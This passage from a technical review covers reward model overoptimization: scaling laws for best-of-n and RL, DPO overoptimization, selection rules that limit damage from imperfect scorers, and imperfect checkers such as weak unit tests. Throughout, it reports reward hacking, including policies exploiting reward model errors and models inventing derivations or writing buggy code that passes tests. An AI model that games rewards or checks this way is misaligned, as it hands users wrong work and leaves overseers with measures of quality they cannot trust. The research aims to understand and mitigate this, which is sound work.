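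KL divergence is also a poor scale for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, which agrees with what Stiennon and colleagues found with human judges. On that plot, reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

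*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) repeated the best-of-n experiment on a small scale. Its gold model had 2.8 billion parameters, and its proxies had 1 billion and were trained on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 comparisons. Quality again rose and then fell. The proxies matched the gold model's rankings poorly, with average rank correlations of 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36.

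### Retraining the scorer along the way

Developers can interrupt the optimization, collect comparisons of the new policy's responses and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies for this, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Dividing a total distance d into k equal rounds gives

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

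Retraining for k rounds adds a total of βd log k to the final gold score. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The formula can't hold for very large k, because the gain would grow without limit.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested retraining with a gold model. Overoptimization shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three. This is consistent with the diminishing returns in the formula. However, the reward models also became more accurate each round, so the assumption of constant α and β didn't hold.

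### How much optimization can a dataset support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their constants depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move at most K nats from the reference model, the achievable gain in true quality grows as

√min(log M, K).

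In the theory, the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, and the reference model samples from the suitable responses without regard to quality. Two separate limits then apply.

One limit on the gain in quality comes from the KL budget K. A standard inequality between averages under two distributions shows that the gain can't exceed K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, where σ is the standard deviation of quality. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). It holds even for a policy built using the true quality of every response. Best-of-100 with a perfect scorer comes close, gaining 2.5 standard deviations at 3.6 nats, where the limit is 2.7.

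The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The data carry no information about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and the exact limit here is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

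Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get near these limits. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which ranks the responses completely with no more than M comparisons. A policy that picks the highest-ranked suitable response, as far as its KL budget allows, gains about σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))). This falls short of the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2 when M and K are large, because log √M is half of log M. The law has the same form when verdicts are noisy, because each response takes part in many comparisons and its share of wins indicates roughly where it ranks.

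Because of the logarithm, more data raises the data limit only slowly. Even if every response suited every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it only from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its labels. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. They then fitted curves of the form a + b f(M) to ten of these peaks. The table shows the share of variance (R²) that the curves explain for the smallest proxy.

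| f(M) | Noiseless labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √log M | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| log M | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| √M | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| M | 57.1% | 53.7% |

With noiseless labels, the predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variance for all three proxy sizes. It fitted about as well when the researchers replaced best-of-n with tilting by the proxy's score. When noise changed about a third of the labels, the form still explained 95% or 96% of the variance for the two proxies tested with noisy labels.

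The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker, because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Statistical tests favored √log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but not for the smallest. The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the benefit attributed to more comparisons may therefore come from a wider range of prompts. Even so, the curve fits well from 600 comparisons upward, which makes a threshold at 2,000 comparisons, like the one Gao and colleagues saw, unlikely. They suspected that some of the threshold's behavior was specific to their set-up.

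The law implies that the KL budget should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, while a larger one adds divergence with no further gain. The divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify ten times as many samples, which adds about 2.3 nats. The law doesn't give a starting value for n, because nobody knows p for a real dataset and the fits test the height of the peak rather than the divergence at which it occurs. A developer would still have to find one good value of n by measuring true quality, and could then scale it as the dataset grows.

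The theorem explains why gains stop, but not why quality falls. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected quality given the data, so the average score of the selected responses equals their average quality, and a larger KL budget cannot lower it. The fall in real experiments must come from reward models that score some of the selected responses too highly, as the flawed reward model does with the paragraph on Sydney.

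### The same pattern without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but too much optimization also makes its results worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data. They used seven values of β and compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against the ones in the dataset.

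Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. With a weak KL constraint, most 6.9-billion-parameter policies peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately.

IPO overoptimized less than DPO and SLiC, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no overoptimization. This is probably because of the shape of its loss. Let m be the quantity inside the sigmoid in DPO's loss. DPO's loss keeps falling as m grows, so training always pushes the two responses further apart. SLiC's loss, max(0, 1 − m), is flat once m reaches 1. IPO's loss, (m − 1)², rises as m grows past 1, which discourages further separation.

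Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as their formula. The results therefore support win rates rising and then falling as d increases, but they don't show which formula is right.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to sparse preference data, which give very different policies the same loss, as in the Australia example. To check whether this also happens outside language models, they trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

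Training statistics were of little use for predicting the decline in quality. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the policy's implied scores on preference pairs was clearly related to win rate. The probability of the chosen responses fell both while the summaries were improving and after they began to get worse, so a drop in it didn't reliably indicate worse summaries. Length explains part of the decline in quality, since weaker models relied on it more, but correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization.

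### How far can a gold model stand in for people?

All these measurements except Stiennon and colleagues' curves use a model as the judge. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully. But the gold model is also learned from comparisons and has its own errors. If the proxy learns those errors, answers that exploit them count as improvements.

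One of Gao and colleagues' sample outputs shows this happening. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, which scored 0.55. Measured quality rose here even though the answer went from right to wrong. Similarly, if the flawed reward model were the gold model in the Australia example, measured quality would keep rising with n even after accuracy began to fall.

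Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also note that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, and their gold model and proxies all came from the GPT-3 family. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a Llama-based gold model and Qwen proxies, but they haven't tested their law with human preferences or with a trained policy.

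*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for research on preference training, includes a direct comparison with people. It trained and evaluated policies with preferences from three sources, increasing the number of PPO steps and the n in best-of-n. The middle column shows how often a single verdict differed from the majority of three others.

| Source of preferences | Disagreement with the majority | Did win rates eventually fall? |
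|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 35% | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, with a quarter of labels flipped | 43% | Yes |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 10% | No |

The single GPT-4 judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but its verdicts were too consistent for it to be a good substitute. AlpacaFarm suggests that much of the overoptimization with human data comes from inconsistent labels, which make the reward model worse. Inconsistency can't be the only cause, because quality also fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the gold labels contained no noise. With a more consistent judge, the peak in quality may lie beyond the range that the AlpacaFarm experiments covered.

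The choice of judge also affected which method looked best. Best-of-1,024 appeared much better than PPO with GPT-4's preferences, but with crowdworkers, PPO won 55% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model and best-of-1,024 won 51%. But the crowdworkers supplied both the training comparisons and the final verdicts, and they tended to prefer longer responses, so these win rates don't reflect any decline in quality that the crowdworkers would overlook.

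## Which selection rules limit the damage from an imperfect scorer?

A developer who can't fix an imperfect scorer can still change the rule for choosing an answer from its scores. Several rules keep accuracy from collapsing as the number of samples grows, but researchers disagree about how much these rules improve on plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

### Is best-of-n already good enough?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the scorer is accurate on average for responses from the reference model. They measure its error as

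ε² = E_ref[(score − true quality)²].

In the Australia example, only the paragraph has a wrong score. It is 2 too high, so ε² = 0.01 × 2² = 0.04.

How much selection can magnify such an error depends on coverage, which Huang and colleagues measure for a policy π as

C(π) = E_π[π(y) / π_ref(y)] = E_ref[(π(y) / π_ref(y))²].

A low C(π) means that the reference model already gives the policy's responses fairly often. C(π) is 1/0.39, or about 2.6, for a policy that always answers "Canberra", and 100 for a policy that always gives the paragraph. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the scoring error under π is at most √(C(π) ε²). This bound is 0.32 for the "Canberra" policy and 2 for the paragraph policy, which equals the scorer's error on the paragraph.

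Huang and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every selection rule. For any rule, there is a case in which it does worse than some policy with good coverage by at least a quarter of √(C ε²). The best possible guarantee is therefore proportional to ε.

Best-of-n can't provide that guarantee. It may miss the good responses if n is too small, a loss that shrinks roughly as C/n. Raising n also magnifies scoring errors, because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it was under the reference model. This second loss can grow as √(n ε²). The two losses balance when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), and their total is then proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-n does no better than this at any n. If ε fell by a factor of 1,000, the best possible guarantee would improve 1,000-fold, but the guarantee for best-of-n would improve only 100-fold.

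Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which is (C − 1)/2. The policy that maximizes the penalized score is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (score(y) − λ) / β),

with λ set so that the probabilities sum to one. Tilting multiplies each probability by an exponential of the score. Here the multiplier rises only in a straight line, so an inflated score gains much less. To sample from this policy, a program draws n responses and works out λ from their scores. It then goes through the responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. With the right β, this rule achieves the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor, and the guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. Actual quality can still fall if it started out above the guaranteed level.

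Sriraman and Block view best-of-n more favorably. They judge a selection rule by its win rate against the reference model, and a scorer by its pairwise error, which is how often it misranks two responses from the reference model. A pair counts as half an error if the scorer gives different scores to equally good responses, or equal scores to responses that differ in quality. In the example, the scorer reverses 0.78% of pairs and breaks a true tie in another 1.2%, so the pairwise error is 1.38%. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal in win rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. Too large an n still causes reward hacking, because the possible loss grows in proportion to n times the pairwise error.

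The two results are compatible because average quality depends on how much better one response is than another, while win rate depends only on which is better. Sriraman and Block explain that earlier proofs against best-of-n use rare responses that strongly affect average quality. In a win rate, each such response counts as only one win or loss, however good or bad it is.

The two measures of scoring error, squared and pairwise, are also independent. Multiplying every score by 10 changes the squared error but not the pairwise error or which response best-of-n picks. Tiny errors among nearly equal responses can reverse the order of many pairs while adding almost nothing to the squared error. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee high average quality. Win rate seems a sensible standard for choosing between drafts of an email, but a poor one where a rare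 answer could do serious harm.

The disagreement mostly disappears when answers are either right or wrong, because win rate then rises and falls with accuracy. Huang and colleagues also prove a better guarantee for best-of-n that depends on worst-case coverage, the largest value of π(y)/π_ref(y) for any response. If the target policy gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference model, this ratio is the same for all of them, so worst-case and average coverage are equal and a well-chosen n is close to optimal. In open-ended writing, worst-case coverage can be much larger than average coverage. Suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in a million samples, the target policy gives it 0.1% of the time, and the two otherwise match. Average coverage is then about 2, but worst-case coverage is 1,000.

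### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Sriraman and Block also propose a simple rule that doesn't get worse as n grows. The rule is to draw n responses, keep the top 1/M by score, and return one of these at random. No response can become more than M times as likely as it is under the reference model. With M = 2.5, the rule keeps the top 40%, and the paragraph can make up at most 2.5% of the output. Drawing more samples only makes the cutoff more precise.

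The table compares four rules on the Australia example, each at its most accurate setting. The last column shows the results when the scorer gives the paragraph 10 instead of 2, with each rule at its best setting for that case.

| Rule | Best setting | Accuracy | Accuracy if the paragraph scored 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting | β = 0.49 | 72% | 41% |
| Best-of-n | n = 8 | 91% | 91% |
| Chi-squared rule | β = 0.41 | 95% | 80% |
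| Random choice from the top fraction | top 40% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

Finding these settings requires knowing which answers are correct. A developer who kept only the top 1% would return the paragraph nearly every time. Sriraman and Block prove that the chi-squared rule's loss in win rate can exceed their own rule's loss by any factor, but they report no experiments, so the size of the difference in practice is not yet known.

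### Tuned best-of-n keeps up in experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the chi-squared rule on math and multiple-choice questions, with about 20,000 responses to each question. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on GSM8K compared with a single sample.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, chi-squared | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-8,192 | Mistral-7B, chi-squared | Mistral-7B, best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
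| OASST | +0.9% | −5.6% | +4.2% | −12.1% |
| Gemma-RM | +5.6% | +4.1% | +25.4% | +22.5% |
| Llama-RM | +12.0% | +12.1% | +57.3% | +58.3% |
| ArmoRM | +12.4% | +13.1% | +53.2% | +63.7% |

The chi-squared rule prevented a loss with OASST, the weakest scorer here, but with ArmoRM and Mistral-7B it gave up part of the gain. The comparison favors the chi-squared rule because Huang and colleagues used its best β but fixed n at 8,192. They report that best-of-n performs about as well when n is properly tuned. Their theory predicts this for questions with right and wrong answers, so these experiments couldn't show the advantage it predicts for the chi-squared rule on other tasks. Sriraman and Block interpret the same results as mostly favoring tuned best-of-n, which was either more accurate or needed fewer samples.

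### Tuning on labeled answers

The obvious way to find a good n is to measure true quality on some examples. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, does this without running best-of-n separately at every n. The developer collects responses with both a score and a trusted quality label, and converts the scores to ranks u between 0 and 1. If Q(u) is the true quality at rank u, the best n satisfies

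∫ Q(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

The left side is the derivative of the selected response's average quality with respect to n. In the example, it is zero at n = 7.8, which rounds to 8. Quality doesn't always rise once and then fall, so a root can also be a minimum or a lower peak, and the whole curve is worth checking.

Khalaf and colleagues apply the same method to two variants of best-of-n. One of them, soft best-of-n, draws n responses and returns one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A higher λ brings it closer to ordinary best-of-n. Raising λ helps as long as score and true quality are positively correlated among the responses the rule returns. At the best λ, that correlation is zero.

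Best-of-Poisson sets the number of samples to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. When scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. Developers can therefore use it to imitate a tilted policy with little computation and adjust its strength continuously. But a low KL divergence for a given average score doesn't make the rule more accurate when the scores are wrong. In the Australia example, its accuracy peaks at 89% with an average of about nine samples, while best-of-8 reaches 91%.

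In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made true quality fall as the score rose among the top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In their tests of reward models trained on a gold model's preferences, tuning soft best-of-n kept quality at its peak as n grew. When a reward model was consistently wrong, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the scores.

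Tuning can't account for an error that is missing from the labeled responses. If a developer labels 100 random responses to the Australia question, there is a 37% chance that none of them is the paragraph. Accuracy would then appear to be about 1 − 0.61ⁿ, which keeps rising with n, so the developer would choose the largest n available. Labeling the responses that selection returns is safer. At n = 64, 47% of these are the paragraph, so the chance of missing it in 20 labels is about three in a million.

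### Penalizing unusual responses

A developer without labels can assume that the scorer is least reliable on unusual responses. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, study regularized best-of-n, which subtracts a penalty from each score before picking the highest. In the KL version, the penalty is the divergence between the reference model and a policy that always gives the response in question. This divergence is just −log π_ref(y), so the rule picks the response with the highest value of

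score(y) + β log π_ref(y).

In the Australia example, this rule ranks "Canberra" above both other answers for any β between 0.27 and 2.32, so it is right whenever at least one sample is "Canberra". Its accuracy is 1 − 0.61ⁿ, which approaches 100% as n grows. If β is above 2.32, the rule prefers "Sydney", the most common answer. The rule also penalizes long responses heavily. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, doubling a response from 200 to 400 tokens lowers its log-probability by about 21, which can easily outweigh any difference in score.

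Another version of regularized best-of-n favors responses that resemble the rest of the batch. It penalizes a response's average distance from the other samples, computed from numerical representations of their meaning. Yu and colleagues object that the computation grows with the square of n. With 512 samples, the rule has to compare about 131,000 pairs. Ichihara and colleagues also tried a much simpler rule based on sentence length, which outperformed the earlier regularized rules in their experiments.

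To explain why such penalties help, Ichihara and colleagues use a result about worst-case errors. The tilted distribution guarantees the highest average score of any policy against an opponent who can lower the scores. The opponent can make any change Δ(y) for which the reference model's average of exp(Δ(y)/β) is at most 1, so large changes are possible only for rare responses. The guarantee applies to sampling from the tilted distribution, not to the rule that picks a single winner. Protection against the worst possible error can also be a poor defense against the error a scorer actually makes. In the Australia example, the tilted distribution is at most 72% accurate, while the single-winner rule gets close to 100%.

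Yu and colleagues use a second network, rather than probability, to measure how unfamiliar a response is. They train this small network on ordinary samples from the language model to predict the features that the reward model computes at one of its internal layers. Its prediction error is low for familiar responses and high for unfamiliar ones. The selection rule, which they call caution, subtracts λ times this error from the reward model's score and picks the response with the highest result. Training the small network requires prompts and samples but no quality labels.

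They tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, were outside its training data. The table shows accuracy with 512 samples.

| How the response is chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
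| Familiarity only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution gained 9.6 points over plain best-of-512. The gap between the peak scores was only 3.3 points, with caution at 82.6% and best-of-n at 79.3%. On the harder tasks, ignoring the reward model worked best.

Some of the benefit of caution may come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, even though it didn't end in the required format. Caution moved it down to 996th and raised a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th to first. If a grading program can't read answers in other formats, favoring familiar formats would raise accuracy even without better judgment of the reasoning.

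A predictor can also be too good to detect unfamiliar responses. A larger predictor with about half the prediction error gave lower accuracy, apparently because it could also predict the features of strange responses. This kind of penalty also can't catch the overrating of a common response. If the reward model had overrated the plain "Sydney", which makes up 60% of the samples, a penalty on unusual responses would have made the error harder to correct.

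### Combining reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models helps if the models make different mistakes. Suppose a second reward model gives the same scores as the flawed one on the Australia question, except that it correctly gives the paragraph 0. The paragraph's average score is then 1, which ties with "Canberra". Taking the lower of the two scores instead gives the paragraph 0, so "Canberra" wins. With this minimum rule, one model's low score is enough to reject a bad answer, but one model's mistake can also reject a good answer. If either model gave "Canberra" 0, its minimum score would tie with that of "Sydney".

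Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, work out how much shared errors matter in a simple case. Suppose m models each choose between a right and a wrong answer. The lead that each gives the right answer has mean 1 and standard deviation σ, leads are normally distributed, and any two models' leads have correlation η. The combined lead has mean m and variance mσ²(1 + η(m − 1)), so the right answer wins with probability

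Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 1, a single model is right 84% of the time. Five independent models are right 99% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 90%, and even infinitely many such models would reach only 92%.

The formula also assumes that each model favors the right answer on average. Reward models trained on verdicts from the judges who preferred the paragraph to "Canberra" would all share that preference, so averaging them wouldn't remove it. In the ensemble study mentioned earlier, Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles help mitigate overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues are more guarded, writing in the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

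Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino suggest using trusted labels to set each model's weight. Their algorithm scores a set of labeled responses with every model, then adjusts the weights step by step to raise the average true quality of the selected responses. A weight can become negative if a model tends to score bad answers above good ones. They report that this makes selection more robust on visual questions and math problems, but the method depends on labels, as HedgeTune does.

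### Capping the scores

Capping the scores limits how much an overrated response can gain. If all scores lie between 0 and B, tilting can make a response at most exp(B/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model, so the KL divergence from that model is at most B/β. In the Australia example, a cap of 1 gives the paragraph the same score as "Canberra", which raises the accuracy of tilting at β = 0.25 from 41% to 95%.

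Capping works differently with best-of-n. A smooth cap, such as a sigmoid, squeezes high scores together without changing their order, so it doesn't affect which response best-of-n picks. A hard cap creates ties, and breaking them at random resembles Sriraman and Block's random choice from the top fraction. In both cases, the cap has to be in the right place. A cap of 2 would leave the paragraph's advantage intact, and no cap can help if a wrong answer scores higher than a right one and both scores are below the cap.

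Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, argue that a cap alone isn't enough, because the KL penalty can preserve an unwanted habit of the reference model. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values these at 1 and 2 respectively. With β = 1, tilting by those values raises the neutral answer only to 23%, while tilting by scores of 0 and 3 raises it to 69%.

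For a given cap B, the best scheme provably gives a response B if its original score is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. The threshold must equal the average original score of the resulting policy, and a program can estimate it for each prompt from samples. With GPT-4 as the judge, responses chosen this way won or tied more than 66% of comparisons with each alternative on average, although ties make that figure hard to interpret.

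The proof assumes the original scores measure what the user really wants, so it guarantees nothing when they are wrong. With the flawed scores for the Australia question, the scheme rewards both "Canberra" and the paragraph at first, and accuracy climbs to 95% as B/β approaches 4.1. Just above 4.1, the threshold exceeds 1, so only the paragraph gets the reward and accuracy drops to about 25%.

### Why the scorer can't supply its own correction

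Suppose a hard math problem has three responses with the same probabilities and scores as in the Australia example, but the response that appears 1% of the time is the only correct proof. Best-of-256 returns the proof 92% of the time, while random choice from the top 40% returns it 2.5% of the time. A rule that uses only scores and probabilities can't distinguish the two problems, so a setting that rejects the invented history of Australia's capital also rejects the proof.

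To tell such cases apart, a developer needs trusted labels or an assumption about where the scorer is reliable. The chi-squared rule and the penalties on unusual responses depend on the scorer being reliable for responses the reference model often gives. An ensemble relies on its members making different mistakes. To set a cap, the developer has to know the score above which further increases no longer indicate a better response.

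Labels can replace these assumptions only if the labels don't share the scorer's bias. If the judges who preferred the polished paragraph also labeled the answers for HedgeTune, most would mark that paragraph as the best response. Larger n would then appear to improve quality, and the tuned rule would return the paragraph almost every time.

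## Do automatic checkers and reasoning judges remove the problem?

For some tasks, a program can give every new answer a trusted label by comparing a math answer with the known solution or running code on a set of tests. In the Australia example, a program that compares the final answer with "Canberra" would give a score of 1 to the correct answer and 0 to both Sydney answers. Best-of-n accuracy would then be 1 − 0.61ⁿ, and drawing more samples would never lower it. But real checkers sometimes pass wrong answers, and many tasks have no checker, so developers often use another language model as the judge.

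### Why developers moved to checkable rewards

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, trained its model R1-Zero with reinforcement learning on math, code and logic problems, without any SFT. Fixed rules rewarded a response for a correct final answer or for code that passed the tests, and for putting its reasoning between the required tags (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

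Guo and colleagues didn't use neural reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies hack such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining a reward model during training would also have taken more compute and complicated the pipeline. Their concern about hacking is understandable because R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 responses each. Across more than five million scored responses, even a very rare scoring error would have had many chances to appear and earn a reward.

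The later model R1 also had to be helpful in ordinary conversation, which no simple rule can score, so Guo and colleagues trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another DeepSeek model. They kept the chosen and rejected responses similar in length overall. They used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. In one example, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy got worse at Codeforces programming problems.

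The final stage raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, from 75.6 to 92.3. But GPT-4 graded that test, and the judge that labeled the reward model's training pairs used ArenaHard's prompt format. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to produce answers that AI judges score highly. Guo and colleagues call it an open challenge to scale up reinforcement learning for tasks such as writing, because a reliable reward is hard to build.

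Even a checker that is always right about the final answer can miss bad reasoning. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a model can guess the answer, invent a derivation and earn the same reward as for a sound solution.

### What a checker's false positives do

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability s, and a checker passes every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. A sample is right and passes with probability s, and is wrong and passes with probability (1 − s)f. Therefore,

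P(right, given that it passed) = s / (s + (1 − s)f).

With f = 0.05, an answer that passes is right 69% of the time if s = 0.1, but only 17% of the time if s = 0.01. Drawing more samples doesn't change these percentages, because the chance of drawing a right answer and the chance of drawing a wrong one that passes stay the same for every sample.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the accuracy for any number of samples N. The program returns a random answer from those that passed, or nothing if none did. Let τ be the share of right answers that pass, and let q = τs + (1 − s)f be the chance that a single sample passes. Then

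P(the program returns a right answer) = (τs / q) × (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ).

The first factor is the accuracy of answers that pass, which sets an upper limit on the product. The second is the chance that at least one sample passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The table uses τ = 1.

| N | s = 0.1, f = 0.05 | s = 0.1, perfect checker | s = 0.01, f = 0.05 | s = 0.01, perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
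| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 55% | 65% | 8% | 10% |
| 100 | 69% | 100% | 17% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 100% | 17% | 100% |

With few samples, the imperfect checker does almost as well as the perfect one, so a small trial can miss the problem. Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by τ/f, which is 20 here. Most passing answers are then right if the odds start at 1 to 9, but not if they start at 1 to 99. To reach 90% accuracy on the harder problem, the checker could pass only about one in 900 wrong answers.

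Still, accuracy never falls as N grows, whereas it does in best-of-n with the flawed reward model. A pass-or-fail checker doesn't rank the answers that pass, so a wrong answer can't beat every right one. Suppose the polished paragraph mentions that parliament chose Sydney over Canberra, and the checker only searches for the word "Canberra". Both the paragraph and the correct answer would pass, and accuracy would level off at 0.39/0.40, or 97.5%. Choosing at random from the top fraction gave the same result at best, because it also treated the two answers as equal.

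Training against an imperfect checker is riskier than selecting with one. On a problem the model never solves, s is zero, so every rewarded response is a false positive. Reinforcement learning makes such responses more common, and because the model uses the same weights for all problems, it may start giving similar responses to problems it could have solved properly.

Rejecting right answers usually does less harm, since the program can draw more samples, but it matters when there are few attempts. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, an AI agent fixed 32.5% with one attempt each. When Iyengar kept only the fixes that an AI judge rated at least 50% likely to be correct, the figure fell to 25.1%.

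### Weak unit tests

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct output, so they miss any bug that those inputs don't trigger. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often this happens on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple programming tasks. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to measure true quality. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted decimals to integers passed the original tests, which contained only integers.

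Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several models, even unlimited sampling couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

Iyengar found that the share of wrong HumanEval programs that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' finding, though it looks like the opposite. The two results can both be true because Stroebl and colleagues compared the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of *wrong* programs that pass. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and Iyengar's two rates apply to every problem, then by the formula a passing program is right 88% of the time for the weak model and 97% for the strong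 one, even though the strong model's mistakes are 20 times as likely to pass. Because f depends on the model as well as the tests, developers need to measure it again whenever they change the model.

More samples can also do harm if returning a wrong program is worse than returning nothing. Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct program and 0 points for no program, and subtracted points for a wrong program that passed the checker. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, even though the calculation ignored the compute needed to generate samples. With a large enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

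Models solve easy problems within a few attempts, so extra attempts mostly produce answers to hard ones. With s = 0.01 and f = 0.05, the formula gives those answers a 17% chance of being right. Returning one does more harm than good on average if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a right one.

Proof checkers, which test every step of a formal proof, don't have this weakness. Stroebl and colleagues treat them as free of false positives, in which case the ceiling is 100% for any problem the model has some chance of solving. If each sample has probability s of being a correct proof, a developer needs about 1/s samples on average to find one. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, and most tasks can't be stated formally.

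### Learned verifiers and AI judges

A developer can use a checker to label training examples, then train a network to predict those labels for new problems whose answers aren't known. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier to estimate the probability that a solution was right.

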